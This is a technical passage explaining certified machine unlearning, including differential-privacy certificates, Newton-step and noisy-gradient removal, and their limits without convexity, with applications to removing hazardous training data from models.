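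The inequality also works in the other direction. If the reference fails 99 per cent of the time, then at μ = 1 the unlearned model fails at least 91 per cent of the time. With a good certificate, therefore, unlearning cannot have made the model much safer than retraining would have. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, that matching a retrained model requires removing only what the forget set added. If the retrained model can answer a question by generalising from other data, the unlearned model should be able to answer it too. They propose to call this goal "untraining" and to reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Whether the reference is itself safe depends on the retain set, whatever the value of μ.

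### What happens after later fine-tuning

The limit also covers changes that other people later make to a model with public weights. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model for 1,000 steps on virology papers and then runs the danger test. Fine-tuning followed by a test is itself a longer test, so the same limit applies, with α now the probability that the attack succeeds on the reference model. If the attack works on 1 per cent of reference models, it works on at most 9.2 per cent of unlearned models at μ = 1. Apart from this possible increase in the attack's success rate, the unlearned model is at least as resistant to relearning as the reference model. Most of the unlearning methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did not achieve this.

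The guarantee holds even if the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set. The earlier condition that later processing must not use the original data does not apply here, because the data are the same in both cases and only the procedure differs. An attack that uses the deleted documents may well succeed, but because the two models are hard to tell apart, it would succeed almost as often on a model never trained on them. The attacker can also adapt the attack to the model's answers, as long as the plan for doing so is the same for both models.

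Developers can use the same property. After the noisy steps that produce the certificate, Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune on the retain set without noise to recover accuracy. The certificate does not change, but the reference is now a retrained model that has also gone through the noisy steps and the fine-tuning. A retrained model that skipped them would be the wrong one to test for danger.

### Certifying every released version

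Developers rarely find all the hazardous documents at once, so they may release several versions of a model, each with more data removed. Kuang and Xia argue that the certificate must then cover the whole sequence of released models, not just each one separately.

If each version carries fresh noise and a similar trace of the deleted records, someone who has downloaded 16 versions can average them, which preserves the trace but cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. By the composition rule, 16 releases that each satisfy μ = 0.27 have a weaker joint guarantee of μ = 1.08. For a danger test that the reference fails 1 per cent of the time, the limit on the failure rate rises from 2 per cent to 11 per cent if the attacker can use all 16 versions.

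Kuang and Xia therefore compare two sequences of models. After each deletion, the developer applies an approximate update in one sequence and retrains exactly in the other, adding noise by the same rule in both. The observer sees every model in one sequence and has to say which sequence it is. With high probability over the training data, the trade-off function must stay above G_μ in both directions, for every policy people might use to choose deletions, up to a total of M records. If a request would exceed this cap, the developer retrains exactly instead of updating.

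### Requests that depend on earlier versions

The policies include adaptive ones, in which people look at the released models before deciding what to delete. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of Alice, who sees no reason to request deletion when a language model first comes out. She makes a request only after other people's deletions have changed the model several times and it starts to reproduce her personal information. Safety testers would behave similarly, probing the latest version for hazardous knowledge and asking for the removal of the documents that seem to be its source. Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions that ignore this behaviour remain popular.

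Gupta and colleagues show how such a definition can fail. In their example, the training data contain two copies of every record, and the developer divides them at random into three parts. A separate model memorises each part, and the three models vote. The system gets a record right only if its copies landed in different parts, which happens two times in three. To delete a record, the developer retrains the models whose parts contained it. If people fix their requests in advance, this procedure is exact, with ε and δ both zero. But if someone looks at the predictions and deletes every record that the system gets right, each remaining record has both copies in the same part, and the system gets all of these records wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining data afresh and get about two thirds right, so an observer can easily tell the difference.

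The weakness arises because the developer drew randomness before the requests and kept using it after the predictions had exposed it. Methods that add new noise after each request do not have this problem. According to Gupta and colleagues, these include methods that minimize a strongly convex loss and then perturb the result.

Kuang and Xia handle adaptive requests one release at a time. Given everything released and deleted so far, μ_t measures how much the next release helps the observer. If μ₁² + μ₂² + … is at most μ² for every possible history, the whole sequence satisfies the guarantee with parameter μ. This is the Pythagorean rule from before, and it holds even if the developer chooses each μ_t after seeing the earlier releases.

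Even exact retraining can leak information about deleted records. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, the model is the sum of the records, and the data are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. People delete all the negative records if the published sum is negative, and all the positive ones otherwise. The first data set has sum −1, so −2 and −1 are deleted and the new model is 2. The second has sum 1, so 1 and 2 are deleted and the new model is −2. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from the new model whether the deleted records included −1 or 1. Comparing a model with a retrained one cannot rule out this leak, because the retrained model has it too. Chourasia and Shah conclude that the remaining records also need differential privacy. This is a serious objection for personal data, but it matters less for hazardous data, because the leak is a hint about which documents the developer removed,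 and the attacker may already have those.

### Why noise should build on earlier noise

Certifying a whole sequence of deletions could require a lot of noise, and Kuang and Xia's main result is a way to avoid most of it. After each deletion, they approximate the retrained model by applying a single correction, called a Newton update, to the original model. After t deletions, the distance between this approximation and the retrained model is at most r_t, which is proportional to t²/n², up to factors that grow slowly with the number of training records n.

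If every release gets independent noise of variance τ², release t contributes r_t²/τ² to the sum that must not exceed μ². The variance must therefore be

τ² = (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_M²)/μ²

The alternative is to keep the noise from the previous release and add a little more, so that the total noise follows a random walk. An observer who already has the previous model then learns nothing new from the part of the gap that was there before. Only the change in the gap since the last release counts as new evidence. Let d_t be the limit on that change. The developer can divide the new noise among the releases so that the total variance, which is largest at the last release, comes to

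(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M)²/μ²

Since r_t grows like t², d_t grows like t² − (t − 1)² = 2t − 1, and these changes add up to M². The random walk therefore ends with a variance proportional to M⁴, the same as a single release after M deletions would need. With independent noise, the variance is instead proportional to the sum of t⁴ from t = 1 to M, which is about M⁵/5, so it is larger by a factor of about M/5. For 100 deletions, one at a time, independent noise needs roughly 20 times the random walk's final variance. The random walk's variance is lower in earlier releases, and halfway through it is a quarter of its final value.

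The difference arises because an attacker can average versions with independent noise to reduce the noise around the trace they share. With a random walk, consecutive versions share most of their noise, so averaging them removes little of it.

Kuang and Xia tested both kinds of noise on simulated data, using logistic regression with four parameters and μ = 1. As they increased the number of records from 2,000 to 128,000 and the cap on deletions from 46 to 1,974, the largest error in each sequence tended to rise with independent noise and fall with the random walk. On 24,000 real credit records with up to 16 deletions, the random walk again gave smaller errors.

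These results assume a smooth convex loss and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow. For neural networks, Koloskova and colleagues' definition extends to successive deletions only if the requests do not depend on the models already released. It therefore does not cover a developer who tests each version to decide what to remove next.

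## What strong convexity and smoothness supply

The Gaussian mechanism converts a bound on the gap between two sets of parameters into a μ, so someone must first prove the bound. The proof is short when the loss is strongly convex and smooth. Such a loss has a single minimum, and removing a few records moves it only a little. Gradient descent also brings runs from any two starting points closer together, so a record's early influence on training fades.

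### How far the minimum moves

Let w_old be the minimizer of the average loss over all n records, and w_re the minimizer over the retain set, after deleting k records. At w_re the gradients of the retained records sum to zero, so only the deleted records contribute to the gradient of the full average loss. If each deleted record's gradient has norm at most L, the full gradient at w_re has norm at most kL/n.

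Strong convexity converts this slope into a distance. Because the loss curves upward by at least m in every direction, the gradient at a distance r from the minimum has a length of at least mr. The two minima are therefore at most

Δ = kL/(mn)

apart. In the example with the records 1, 2 and 9, the gradient of the deleted record at 1.5 is 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. Dividing its length by three records gives 2.5, and m is 1, so the bound is 2.5. This is exactly the distance from 4 to 1.5.

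The role of m is easiest to see in the loss x²/2 + tx, where t is a tilt that depends on the data. The minimum is at x = −t. If removing the forget set changes t from −0.1 to 0.1, the minimum moves from 0.1 to −0.1, a distance of 0.2. A certificate with μ = 0.27 then needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.2/0.27, or about 0.74. If the curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, the same change of tilt would move the minimum by 20, and the noise would have to be 74. (With two valleys instead of one, even a tiny change of tilt can move the lowest point from one valley to the other.)

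Developers can add curvature through weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of the parameter vector. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes any convex loss strongly convex. It also pulls all the parameters towards zero, and a strong penalty makes the model less accurate. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit far from the minimum, so no single bound L holds everywhere. Proofs therefore keep the parameters in a bounded region or apply L only to the part of the loss without the penalty.

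Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove a version of the bound that replaces the worst case L with the actual gradient of the deleted data at the retrained model. This gradient is small when the retrained model already predicts the deleted records well, for example because the retain set contains many similar ones. It is probably larger for hazardous documents. If nothing in the retain set covers the same content, the retrained model predicts them badly and deleting them moves the minimum further, so the documents whose removal would most improve safety may also need the most noise.

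The result also covers losses that are flat at the bottom. The loss x⁴/4 + tx has no curvature at its minimum when t = 0, and changing t from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the minimum by 0.93. Making both values of t a thousand times smaller reduces this movement only tenfold, because the minimum's position depends on the cube root of t. With x²/2 in place of x⁴/4, the movement would shrink a thousandfold.

### One Newton step and then noise

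A developer could leave the old parameters alone and add noise with a standard deviation of Δ/μ. The Newton update removes most of the gap first, so that much less noise is needed. Let R be the average loss on the retain set. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute g, the gradient of R at w_old. All n gradients add up to zero there, so g equals minus the sum of the deleted records' gradients, divided by n − k.
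2. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of R at w_old, also known as the Hessian.
3. Move to w_new = w_old − H⁻¹g.
4. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.

The third step is to treat R as quadratic. The gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate, so at a point w it would equal g + H(w − w_old). Setting this to zero and solving for w gives w_new. With the records 1, 2 and 9, g is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and H is 1, so the update moves from 4 to exactly 1.5. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this kind of certificate, points out that the update is exact for every least-squares regression and needs no noise there.

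For other losses, the curvature changes between w_old and w_re. Let H̄ be its average along the line between them. The gradient of R is zero at w_re, so g = H̄(w_old − w_re), and therefore

w_new − w_re = H⁻¹(H − H̄)(w_old − w_re)

If the curvature changes by at most ρ times the distance moved, H and H̄ differ by at most ρΔ/2. Strong convexity limits H⁻¹ to 1/m. The remaining gap is therefore at most

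ρΔ²/(2m) = ρk²L²/(2m³n²)

and dividing it by μ gives the σ for the fourth step. Squaring Δ helps a great deal when Δ is small, but the formula has m³ in the denominator. The table shows the effect for 10 deletions from 10,000 records, with L = 1 and ρ = 1/4, the value that Guo and colleagues use for logistic regression.

| Curvature m | Largest gap before the step | Largest gap after the step | σ for μ = 0.27 |
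|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000125 | 0.00000046 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000125 | 0.00046 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the proven limit is worse after the step than before it, so a developer relying on these bounds would do better to skip the update.

A bound that has to hold for every possible data set must set m to the smallest curvature that any of them could have. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) instead uses the curvature of the actual retain set and proves that the (ε, δ) guarantee still holds. If that curvature is twice the worst-case value, the noise falls by a factor of eight. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data and find it much tighter in practice than their general formula.

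Guo and colleagues instead add the noise to the loss before training, as a random linear term like the tilt t in the earlier example. This term hides the small nonzero gradient that an imperfect removal leaves. The developer therefore has to plan for deletion before training.

The noise can also vary by direction. Doikov and Koloskova add less where the retained data determine the parameters firmly and more where the loss is nearly flat, which disturbs the predictions less for the same certificate. They also take as many Newton steps as necessary, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. A correction keeps the steps reliable when the old and retrained models are far apart. Because there is only one minimum, every further step approaches the model that retraining would have produced, so a developer can reduce the noise as far as desired by computing for longer.

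However, each Newton step requires computing the Hessian, which takes on the order of d²n operations, and inverting it, which takes about d³. For a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, like those O'Brien and colleagues trained, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. No developer could store a matrix that large, so this method could not be used on such a model even if its loss were convex.

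### When there are as many parameters as records

The formula for the remaining gap has n² in the denominator, so the gap is small when n is large, provided that m, L and ρ stay fixed as n grows. Pandey and colleagues show that m does not stay fixed when the number of parameters grows along with the number of records, even in ridge regression (least-squares regression with weight decay).

For a record with features x and outcome y, the loss with its share of the penalty is (y − x·w)² + (λ/n)‖w‖². The curvature of this loss is 2‖x‖² + 2λ/n in the direction of x. In the other d − 1 directions, only the penalty contributes, so the curvature is 2λ/n. Keeping the larger curvature fixed means keeping the length of x at about 1. Then m = 2λ/n, which shrinks as n grows unless λ grows too.

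Raising λ in proportion to n would keep m fixed, but it would make the model useless. With n = d = 1,000 and random features of length about 1, the data contribute at most about 8 to the curvature of the total loss in any direction, because the thousand records are spread over a thousand directions. A penalty with λ = 500 would give m = 1, but it would add 1,000 to the curvature in every direction and shrink every coefficient to less than 1 per cent of its unpenalised value. With a reasonable λ of 0.5, m is 0.001 and M is about 2.

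With λ = 0.5, the regression's total loss is still well behaved, with curvature between about 1 and 9 in every direction. The problem arises in proofs that require each record's loss to be strongly convex on its own, such as those in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), which analyses unlearning by gradient descent. Its main result is that the number of records a developer can delete for a given loss of accuracy need not fall as the number of parameters, d, rises, whereas the best earlier guarantee fell in proportion to 1/d^(1/4). This result requires m and M to stay fixed, but in ridge regression they cannot both do so when d is proportional to n.

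Substituting m = 2λ/n into the earlier formulas shows how loose the bounds are. The bound on how far the minimum moves becomes kL/(2λ), which no longer falls as n grows. The bound on the gap left after a Newton step grows in proportion to n, although the actual gap shrinks.

Pandey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming more about the data and less about each record's loss. Their model predicts outcomes from a weighted sum of the features, as linear and logistic regression do. The loss must be convex and three times differentiable, and its derivatives may grow no faster than a power of the outcome and the prediction. Only the penalty must be strongly convex, with constant ν. The records must be independent draws from one distribution, with features that average zero, rarely take extreme values and have a typical length that does not grow with d.

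Randomness helps because the movement of the minimum is spread over about d directions. A retained record's features point in a direction nearly unrelated to that movement, so its prediction changes by only about 1/√n. The curvature depends on these predictions, so it hardly changes either, which makes the Newton step accurate. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) proved the limit on the remaining gap for normally distributed features. Pandey and colleagues extend it to other distributions with similarly light tails.

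Their Theorem 2 states that one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise gives a certificate of μ, with high probability over the training data, if

σ = r/μ, where r = C(n) · √(k³/(2λνn))

Here C(n) stands for factors that grow no faster than a power of log n.

Theorem 3 bounds the error on a new record, measured as before against the retrained model without noise. When μ, λ and ν are fixed, the bound is proportional to k²/√n, again up to powers of log n. The error therefore vanishes as n grows, if k grows more slowly than n^(1/4). The additional √k appears because the proof requires the prediction for a new record to be accurate for every possible forget set at once.

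When σ is proportional to 1/√n and d is proportional to n, the total length of the noise, about σ√d, stays roughly constant as n grows. But a prediction depends only on the part of the noise that lies along the record's features, and this part has a standard deviation of about σ.

The condition on k is restrictive. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, of a million about 32, and of a trillion 1,000. These figures show only how the limit grows with n, and the logarithmic factors could make the real limits higher or lower. A hazardous forget set can still be far larger. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents, and any fixed percentage grows in proportion to n.

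When the number of parameters d stays fixed, the limits are much looser. Kuang and Xia prove that, with noise that follows a random walk, the error of every released model vanishes if the total number of deletions grows like n^γ for any γ below 1. With independent noise, their proof requires γ below 4/5. They leave open the case in which d grows with n.

### One step or two

Zou and colleagues concluded that one Newton step is not enough when there are as many parameters as records, even for a single deletion, but Pandey and colleagues later concluded that one step is enough. The two results, which share three authors (Zou, Auddy and Maleki), are compatible because they use different guarantees and different noise.

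Zou and colleagues require an ε guarantee with δ = 0, which makes no exception for rare events. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy this guarantee, so they use a form of Laplace noise whose density falls exponentially with its length. In d dimensions, the average length of this noise is dr/ε, compared with about √d · r/μ for Gaussian noise. At d = 5,000, with the same number for ε and μ, the Laplace noise is about 71 times as long on average.

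This factor of √d determines how many Newton steps are needed. After one step, r is about 1/√n for a single deletion. Gaussian noise then changes a prediction by about 1/√n, but with Laplace noise the √d cancels the 1/√n, and the error stays the same however much data there is. A second step reduces r to about 1/n, so the error with Laplace noise also falls as 1/√n. Larger forget sets take more steps: by Zou and colleagues' formula, removing 31 records out of a million would take four. Their theory stops working when k grows as fast as n^(1/3).

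Pandey and colleagues compared Gaussian and Laplace noise after a single step in simulated logistic regressions with weight decay. They kept the number of records equal to the number of parameters, p, and increased both from 500 to 5,000. They deleted 1, 5 or 10 records and repeated each experiment 200 times with μ or ε at 0.75. With Gaussian noise, the error on new records fell as p to the power −0.47, −0.54 and −0.51, close to the theoretical −0.5. With Laplace noise, the exponents were 0.03, −0.03 and −0.01, so the error barely changed as p grew. The pattern was the same with twice as many parameters as records.

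A second set of simulations increased the number of deletions, k, from 5 to 50. The error with Gaussian noise rose roughly as k^1.4, more slowly than the k² in the theorem, so the true limit on k may be looser than n^(1/4). However, for deletions of more than one record, the simulations used 1,000 randomly chosen forget sets instead of all possible ones. Hazardous documents resemble each other, so removing them together could move the model further than removing a random selection of the same size.

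The comparison also favours Gaussian noise somewhat, because μ = 0.75 is mostly a weaker guarantee than ε = 0.75. If a reference model fails a danger test once in a million draws, the unlearned model can fail up to 31 times in a million under μ = 0.75, but only 2.1 times under ε = 0.75. By Kulynych and Honkela's cautious rule, the μ that matches ε = 0.75 is 0.15, which takes five times as much Gaussian noise. This would raise the Gaussian error but not change how it falls with n, and at d = 5,000 the Laplace noise would still be about 14 times as long. One step is therefore enough for a developer who accepts a Gaussian certificate. A developer who wants the same protection for arbitrarily rare events can get it by computing at least one more Hessian.

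### How gradient steps contract

Newton steps use strong convexity to measure a gap once. Gradient descent can use it at every step. Take two copies of a model with one parameter, at w and v, and apply the same gradient step to both. The difference between their slopes equals the curvature h somewhere between them, times w − v, so the new distance is the old one multiplied by |1 − ηh|. With many parameters, the same holds with curvatures between m and M, and the distance shrinks at least by the factor

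c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|)

The factor c is below 1 whenever the learning rate η is between 0 and 2/M. Strong convexity makes the points move closer in every direction, and smoothness keeps them from overshooting. With m = 0.1, M = 1 and η = 1, for example, c is 0.9. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, m is 0 and c is 1, so the steps never push the points apart but may not bring them closer.

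Contraction gives a simple way to unlearn. The developer starts from the old model and runs T steps of gradient descent on the retain set. The same steps would leave the retrained model unchanged because it is already at the minimum, so the gap between the two models shrinks from Δ to at most c^T · Δ. At c = 0.9, 22 steps reduce the gap tenfold and 44 steps a hundredfold. In the example where the minimum moved by 0.2, running 22 steps before adding the noise would reduce the necessary σ from 0.74 to 0.073. This method needs no Hessian, but it is slow when m is small. With m = 0.001 and M = 2, as in the ridge regression with 1,000 records, c is at best about 0.999, and a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

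### Why μ levels off in noisy training

Contraction also limits how much a model reveals if training itself is noisy. Suppose each training step adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the average gradient before multiplying it by η, and two runs start from the same point with data that differ in one record. Let L now be the largest difference between the gradients of any two records. One step moves the runs apart by at most s = ηL/n and adds noise with standard deviation ησ to the parameters, so a single step has μ₁ = L/(nσ).

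The composition rule gives μ₁√T for T steps because it treats every intermediate model as released. If the developer releases only the last model, the differences from early steps have had time to shrink.

A quadratic loss with the same curvature in every direction shows how much this helps. Each step multiplies the gap between the two runs by c and adds s, so the gap approaches s/(1 − c), which is 10s at c = 0.9. Each step also multiplies the accumulated noise by c before adding new noise, so the noise's standard deviation approaches ησ/√(1 − c²), or 2.29ησ. The final outputs are normally distributed, so μ is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and it levels off at 10/2.29 ≈ 4.4 times μ₁.

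For other strongly convex losses, the final distribution is not normal and usually has no formula. Bok and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee is never worse than in the quadratic case. Their method, shifted interpolation, adds an imaginary third run to the two real runs, A and B. The third run starts at the same point as B and uses B's data, but at every step t it also moves a short distance a_t towards A. The last shift takes it exactly to A's final position, so comparing A with B at the end is the same as comparing the third run with B.

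The third run uses the same random noise as A, so the distance between these two has a definite upper limit. If the limit is z before a step, contraction and the differing record change it to cz + s, and the shift then reduces it by a_t. Compared with B, the third run differs only in its shifts. The noise at each step partly hides the shift, which adds at most a_t/(ησ) to what an observer can learn. By the composition rule,

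μ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T²)/(ησ)

The remaining task is to choose the shifts. An early shift does less to close the final gap, because contraction shrinks it along with everything else. To leave no gap at the end, the shifts must satisfy

c^(T−1) · a₁ + … + c · a_(T−1) + a_T = s(1 + c + … + c^(T−1))

The sum of squares is smallest when a_t is proportional to c^(T−t), so that the largest shifts come last. For two steps with c = 0.5 and s = 1, the right-hand side is 1.5, and the best shifts are 0.6 and 1.2. The square root of their sum of squares is 1.34, slightly below the √2 ≈ 1.41 from plain composition. For T steps, this choice gives Bok and colleagues' result for noisy gradient descent:

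μ = μ₁ · √[(1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T)]

| Steps T | μ/μ₁ with c = 0.9 | μ/μ₁ by plain composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 100 |

For learning rates up to 2/(M + m), the formula is the best possible without further assumptions, because some quadratic losses reach it exactly. Bok and colleagues describe it as the first exact privacy analysis for strongly convex losses in general. In terms of Rényi divergence, it improves on the best earlier bounds by a factor of two.

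They also tested a version for training in batches, using logistic regression with weight decay on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 200 passes through the data, plain composition gave ε = 83.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the earlier Rényi analysis gave 9.9, and the new bound gave 7.6. All three bounds apply to the same trained model and differ only in how they are proved. Longer training also raised accuracy on new images, from 90.1 per cent after 50 passes to 91.4 per cent after 200.

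If the loss is only convex, c is 1 and the formula gives √T again, so μ keeps growing with T. Bok and colleagues show that a developer can still cap μ by confining the parameters to a region of diameter D and moving them back to its edge whenever a step takes them outside. The cap is about 2√(D/s) times μ₁. If D is 100 times s, for instance, μ stops at about 20 times μ₁, whereas plain composition gives a larger μ once training runs past 400 steps.

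The same method covers noisy training on the retain set after a deletion. Both runs then use the same data, so s is zero, but they start Δ apart, and the shifts only have to close the part of that gap that remains after contraction. For the quadratic loss, the final μ is c^T · Δ divided by the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Taking the steps without noise and adding noise of that standard deviation at the end would give the same μ. Noise at every step is more useful when nobody can prove that the steps contract and clipping has to limit the gap instead.

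## What fails without convexity, and certificates that keep smoothness

The loss (x² − 1)²/4 + tx has two valleys, near x = −1 and x = 1, and a hill about 0.25 high between them. As before, t is a tilt that depends on the data, and the right-hand valley is deeper when t is negative and the left-hand one when it is positive. If removing the forget set changes t from −0.1 to 0.1, the lowest point jumps from 1.05 to −1.05, a distance of about 2.1. Certifying μ = 0.27 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.8, ten times as much as for the convex loss x²/2 + tx. About 80 per cent of the time, this noise puts the parameter more than 2 from x = 0, where the loss is at least eight times as high as at the top of the hill.

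More data would not solve the problem. One record among a million barely changes the tilt t, and the minimum of the convex loss moves only in proportion to that change. But when the loss has two valleys, changing t from −0.001 to 0.001 still moves the lowest point by 2.

But gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts, so it may not reach the lowest point. A run that starts at x = 1 stays in the right-hand valley with either tilt, and ends at 1.05 or 0.95. A run that starts at 0 goes right when t is −0.1 and left when t is 0.1, so the original and retrained models are again 2.1 apart. Further training on the retain set can't close this gap, because gradient descent on the new loss moves the old model from 1.05 to 0.95 and stops there, while the retrained model is at −1.05.

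### How small differences grow

Where the loss curves downward, the curvature h is negative, so each gradient step multiplies the distance between two copies of a model by |1 − ηh|, which is above 1. Smoothness keeps h from going below −M, so a step stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + ηM. If ηM is 0.01, this bound is 1.01 per step, which compounds to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

The two-valley loss comes close to this limit near the top of its hill, where the curvature is −1. With no tilt and η = 0.01, two runs that start 0.0001 apart on opposite sides of the top are 1.9 apart after about 1,100 steps. They then stop separating because each has reached a valley. A bound proved from smoothness alone keeps growing by 1 per cent a step, because smoothness doesn't guarantee that the runs will stop separating.

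Adding noise at every step can also hide a difference. The composition rule doesn't require convexity, but its μ grows with √T. Researchers had hoped to prove that when the developer releases only the last model, μ levels off for all losses, as it does for strongly convex ones.

### A loss that keeps a record of every step

Annamalai (2024) proved in *It's Our Loss* that no such result can hold for every loss. The counterexample uses DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of records, clips each record's gradient to a maximum length, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. All the records in the example are 0, except for one record of 1 that may or may not be in the data, and the observer has to decide whether it is.

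If the observer sees every intermediate model, each step gives them one noisy number, centred on 1 if the batch contained the special record and on 0 otherwise. The best test measures each number's evidence for the record's presence as a log-likelihood ratio and adds up the results. Annamalai designed a loss whose gradient performs this calculation during training and stores the running total in the model's single parameter.

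Suppose the parameter is 371.2. The 370 represents a running total of 0.37, and the 1.2 is the latest noisy number. The next step works as follows:

1. Decoding: rounding to the nearest 10 separates the total, 370, from the latest number, 1.2.
2. Testing: if each batch contains a tenth of the records and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the number 1.2 adds 0.10 to the evidence.
3. Encoding: the gradient adds 100 to the parameter and removes the 1.2, which leaves 470. The records in the batch and the fresh noise then supply the next noisy number.

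Clipping would normally prevent a jump of 100. Annamalai avoids this limit by using ten billion records, so each record in the batch contributes a tiny part of the jump. An observer who sees only the last parameter can decode it once more to recover the total, which is the only information the best test would use from the full sequence.

In 10,000 simulated runs, this attack's error rates almost exactly matched those predicted for an observer who sees every step. Annamalai also tested guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each time the last parameter alone revealed as much as the guarantee allowed.

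Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people use have some property that prevents the effect. In earlier tests on ordinary losses, the last model usually revealed less than the composition rule allows, but the difference almost disappeared when every step used all the data.

The counterexample also depends on training with the record whose presence the observer wants to detect. Every step can add evidence because its batch may include the record. When a developer unlearns by training further on the retain set, no step uses the forget set, so the noisy steps can't add to the evidence already in the starting point. The counterexample therefore doesn't rule out useful certificates for this kind of unlearning.

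### Guarantees for noisy training without convexity

The gradient of Annamalai's loss jumps wherever the rounding changes. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) shows that a guarantee can level off without convexity if there are no such jumps. It assumes that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times some power, between 0 and 1, of the distance between the points. A power of 1 gives ordinary smoothness. Smaller powers also allow losses such as |x|^(4/3), whose slope changes infinitely fast at zero but doesn't jump. The result also requires the algorithm to clip the gradients and keep the parameters in a bounded region.

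Their proof uses shifts like those in Bok and colleagues' method, but in the opposite order. Each step can now stretch distances by a factor of c = 1 + ηM, so the largest shifts come first, before the gap grows.

One part of the proof applies directly to unlearning, because it compares two runs that use the same data but start Δ apart. If each step adds noise with standard deviation s to the parameters, then after many steps Chien and Li's bound on the Rényi divergence is the same as for two bell curves that are Δ√(c² − 1)/s standard deviations apart. For c = 1.01 this is 0.14Δ/s, about a seventh of the Δ/s from adding noise once. With smoothness alone, continued noisy training therefore improves the guarantee only up to this limit, whereas if c were 1, the bound would fall towards zero as the number of steps grew.

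The result for training is similarly limited. It improves on the composition rule only after an initial period, which is longer for non-convex losses. Chien and Li estimated the constants for a small two-layer network, but they don't claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general.

In an earlier paper, *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses*, Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) prove without assuming convexity or smoothness that δ levels off for any chosen ε if the parameters stay in a bounded region. In their numerical example, the region's diameter is 3 times the standard deviation of the noise, each batch contains 0.1 per cent of the records, and δ levels off at a little over 0.001 for ε = 3. By the same formula, a region 10 standard deviations wide gives a δ above 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. With a million parameters, the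 noise vector added in one step is about 1,000 standard deviations long, so if the model were confined to a region 3 standard deviations wide, the noise would determine its parameters almost entirely.

### Noise that moves the model between valleys

The jump from one valley to the other matters less if the model never settles in either. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to prove a certificate of removal for smooth non-convex losses. At every step, the algorithm updates the parameters by gradient descent, adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ησ² to each one, and moves them back into a ball of radius B if they have left it. The paper proves that the model's distribution converges to the same limit from any starting point, however many valleys the loss has.

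In the two-valley example, the noise occasionally carries the parameter over the hill. If the steps are small, the long-run probability density at x is roughly proportional to e^(−loss/σ²). With σ² = 0.25, the parameter is on the right about two thirds of the time when t is −0.1, and about one third of the time when t is 0.1. Changing t from −0.001 to 0.001 lowers the probability of being on the right only from 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. So a small change in the data again has a small effect, even though the lowest point still jumps by 2.

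However, crossing the hill can take a very long time. The average time is roughly proportional to e^(0.25/σ²), which is 2.7 for σ² = 0.25 but 70 billion for σ² = 0.01. With little noise, the model is accurate but practically never reaches its long-run distribution.

To unlearn, the developer runs the same noisy algorithm on the retain set, starting from the old model. The reference model is one trained with noise on the retain set until its distribution converged. At the start, the Rényi divergence between the two is at most proportional to k²/n². Chien and colleagues prove that it then shrinks exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. The rate depends on the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on the long-run distribution ν. The condition holds with constant C if every other distribution ρ satisfies

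KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ (C/2) · E_ρ[‖∇ log(ρ/ν)‖²]

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are overall. The right-hand side measures how quickly their ratio varies from place to place. When C is small, any overall difference comes with local variation in the ratio, which noisy gradient steps smooth out quickly.

Two deep valleys make C large. Let ν be spread equally over both valleys, and let ρ be the same distribution confined to one of them. The ratio ρ/ν is 2 throughout that valley and changes only at the hill between the two, where there is hardly any probability. This makes the right-hand side of the inequality tiny unless C is huge, but the left-hand side is log 2. For a strongly convex loss, C is only about σ²/m.

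Chien and colleagues prove an upper limit on C for every smooth loss in the ball, but it grows exponentially with B²/(ησ²). With B = 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is more than 10⁸⁸, so the guaranteed reduction in divergence at each step is less than one part in 10⁸⁹. The real rate may be far better, but a certificate can use only a proven rate.

Chien and colleagues say that the non-convex bound isn't tight enough to use, and they ran their experiments on logistic regression with weight decay. Removing 100 records with a guarantee of ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining, and accuracy was similar. These experiments show that the method can save computation for strongly convex losses, but they aren't evidence that it works for deep networks.

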